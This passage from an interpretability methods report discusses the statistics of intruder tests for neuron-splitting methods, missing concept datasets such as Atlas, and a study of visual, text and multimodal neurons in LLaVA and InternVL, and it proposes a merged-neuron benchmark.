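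Small gaps take far more questions to detect. In Gemma's layer 16, the intruder scores were 20.3% for the original neurons and 20.8% for DUNE. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 102,000 independent questions per method, and the gap would mean only that the judge recognised the intruder in an extra 0.6% of tests.

Several things could make the result less certain than 2.6 standard errors suggests:

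- **Several questions per unit.** Ten questions on each of 100 units give less information than one question on each of 1,000, because answers about the same unit tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.1, the standard error grows by √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1.38, and the gap falls to 1.9 standard errors.
- **Differences between runs.** If each method's true score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error rises to 0.034 and the gap falls to 1.5. Three runs of each method, with 1,000 units per run, would bring it back to about 2.5.
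- **Many comparisons.** Six methods make 15 pairs. Holm's correction, which *evalci* offers, requires the smallest of 15 p-values to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. A p-value of 0.008 would not pass if it were the smallest. The group can avoid this by naming its main comparison in advance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead analyses all the methods in a single statistical model, which can also allow for related questions.

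*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard errors here are too small by the same proportion, the gap would fall to between 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors.

The group can make the comparison more precise by pairing one subunit from the new method with one from the random split of the same neuron, then analysing the differences within pairs. If the paired answers correlate at 0.2, the gap rises to about 3.0 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons of language models. SAE latents have no parent neuron, so they cannot be paired this way.

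Even a reliable difference between the methods wouldn't show how many units are coherent. After correcting for guessing, the judge recognises the intruder in (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 7.5% of tests for the new method. This could mean that 75 of the 1,000 units are perfectly clear and the rest are meaningless, or that every unit is slightly coherent. One question per unit can't distinguish these possibilities, but 20 questions on each of 100 units could.

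The average could also come mostly from strong activations. Scores of 62% in the strongest tenth of the range and 22% in the other nine tenths also average 26%. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over the range, each tenth has only 100, so its score has a standard error of about four percentage points.

The result would not show that the clear units are monosemantic, since a neuron that responds to two distinct concepts can score 75%. It also would not show whether the units affect the output, whether they are clear on other text, or whether the method is better than an SAE.

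### Measurements that are missing

Evaluators lack a broad text data set with labelled concepts. Each of the 113 data sets that worked best in Chanin's audit is a yes-or-no task, and together they cover only a small part of what a language model might represent.

The closest resource is Atlas, introduced in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The team built it because no suitable concept library existed at the scale of modern training data. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label new text. The model has labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

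Atlas could show whether a unit responds to several labelled concepts, including ones no one thought to test. But it labels chunks of text instead of single tokens, so it may not help with units that respond to punctuation, grammar or particular words. A model also writes the labels, so evaluators would need to check them by hand for the concepts that a result depends on.

Madsen and colleagues used these labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. The model might also provide a test with known answers on real text. An evaluator could apply a disentanglement method to the activations that feed this layer and check whether it finds the named concepts. Success would be only a first step, because Steerling-8B's training encouraged it to represent those concepts clearly, and ordinary training does not.

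Evaluators also need a standard test of how typical units affect the output. RAVEL covers facts about a few kinds of entity, and steering tests usually start from concepts already named. The switching-off test needs only groups of activating passages, so evaluators could run it on a random sample of units. They would still need to agree on how to group the passages, because using a method's own clusters would favour that method.

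### A common test for images and text

No existing score means the same thing for an image backbone and a language model. Researchers could develop one using vision-language models, because the same neurons in these models process image and text tokens.

Xu and colleagues measured how neurons in two such models divide between image and text input. For each neuron, they took the 50 most activating pairs from a set of 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. A pair counted as visual if it strongly activated the neuron on more than four image tokens but no more than two text tokens. They defined text pairs in the corresponding way, and multimodal pairs were those that strongly activated the neuron on enough tokens of both kinds. The table gives the share of neurons with more than 80% of their pairs in one category, followed by the average simulation score for 800 neurons of each type.

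| Neuron type | LLaVA 1.5: share | Score | InternVL 2.5: share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 0.160 | 8.6% | 0.148 |
| Text | 14.2% | 0.240 | 5.6% | 0.194 |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 0.235 | 3.5% | 0.185 |
| Weak response to both | 5.7% | not scored | 12.8% | not scored |

About 70% of the neurons in each model fit no category this clearly. Multimodal neurons were more common in later layers, so an evaluator should look for them there. Some were polysemantic, including one that responded to doughnuts and carrots. Another responded to aeroplanes and airports, which Xu and colleagues note could count as two concepts or as the single concept of aviation.

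The scores for visual and text neurons are not comparable because the simulators differed, and a multimodal neuron's score averages the two kinds. In a control in the same study, GPT-4o wrote explanations from random pairs instead of the strongest ones. The score for LLaVA's text neurons fell from 0.240 to 0.149, but the score for its visual neurons fell only from 0.160 to 0.140. The image simulator may be too crude for better explanations to score much higher.

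The data limit the results too. Each description follows its picture, so a neuron's activity on the word "doughnuts" may partly reflect the picture of doughnuts the model just processed. Showing pictures and text separately would remove this influence. Descriptions of everyday photographs also contain little code or legal text, so some neurons that seemed weak may respond to material outside the sample. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons most likely to be of this type, its accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 65.6% to 58.9%, compared with 54.3% when they removed the same number at random.

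An evaluator could have one vision-language judge take the same intruder test for both models, using cropped pictures for the vision backbone and short passages for the language model. The raw scores would still not be comparable, because the judge may be better at recognising pictures.

One way to put them on a common scale is to make polysemantic neurons on purpose. The evaluator takes two clear units with different concepts from the same layer and adds their incoming weights and biases. This gives a new unit whose pre-activation is the sum of theirs. The method then has to split it, and the score is

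(score after splitting − score when merged) / (score of the clear units − score when merged).

Suppose the clear units score 0.90 on pictures, the merged unit 0.70 and the recovered parts 0.80. The method has recovered half of the score lost to merging. If the corresponding text scores are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.54, it has recovered 60%. The raw gain is slightly larger for pictures, but the method has recovered a larger share of the loss on text.

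This measure suits methods that split individual neurons. It would probably overstate how well they work on natural neurons, because the evaluator starts with two clear concepts, while a natural neuron may mix many overlapping ones. It also needs units that are clear on both kinds of input, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that only a small share of neurons would qualify.
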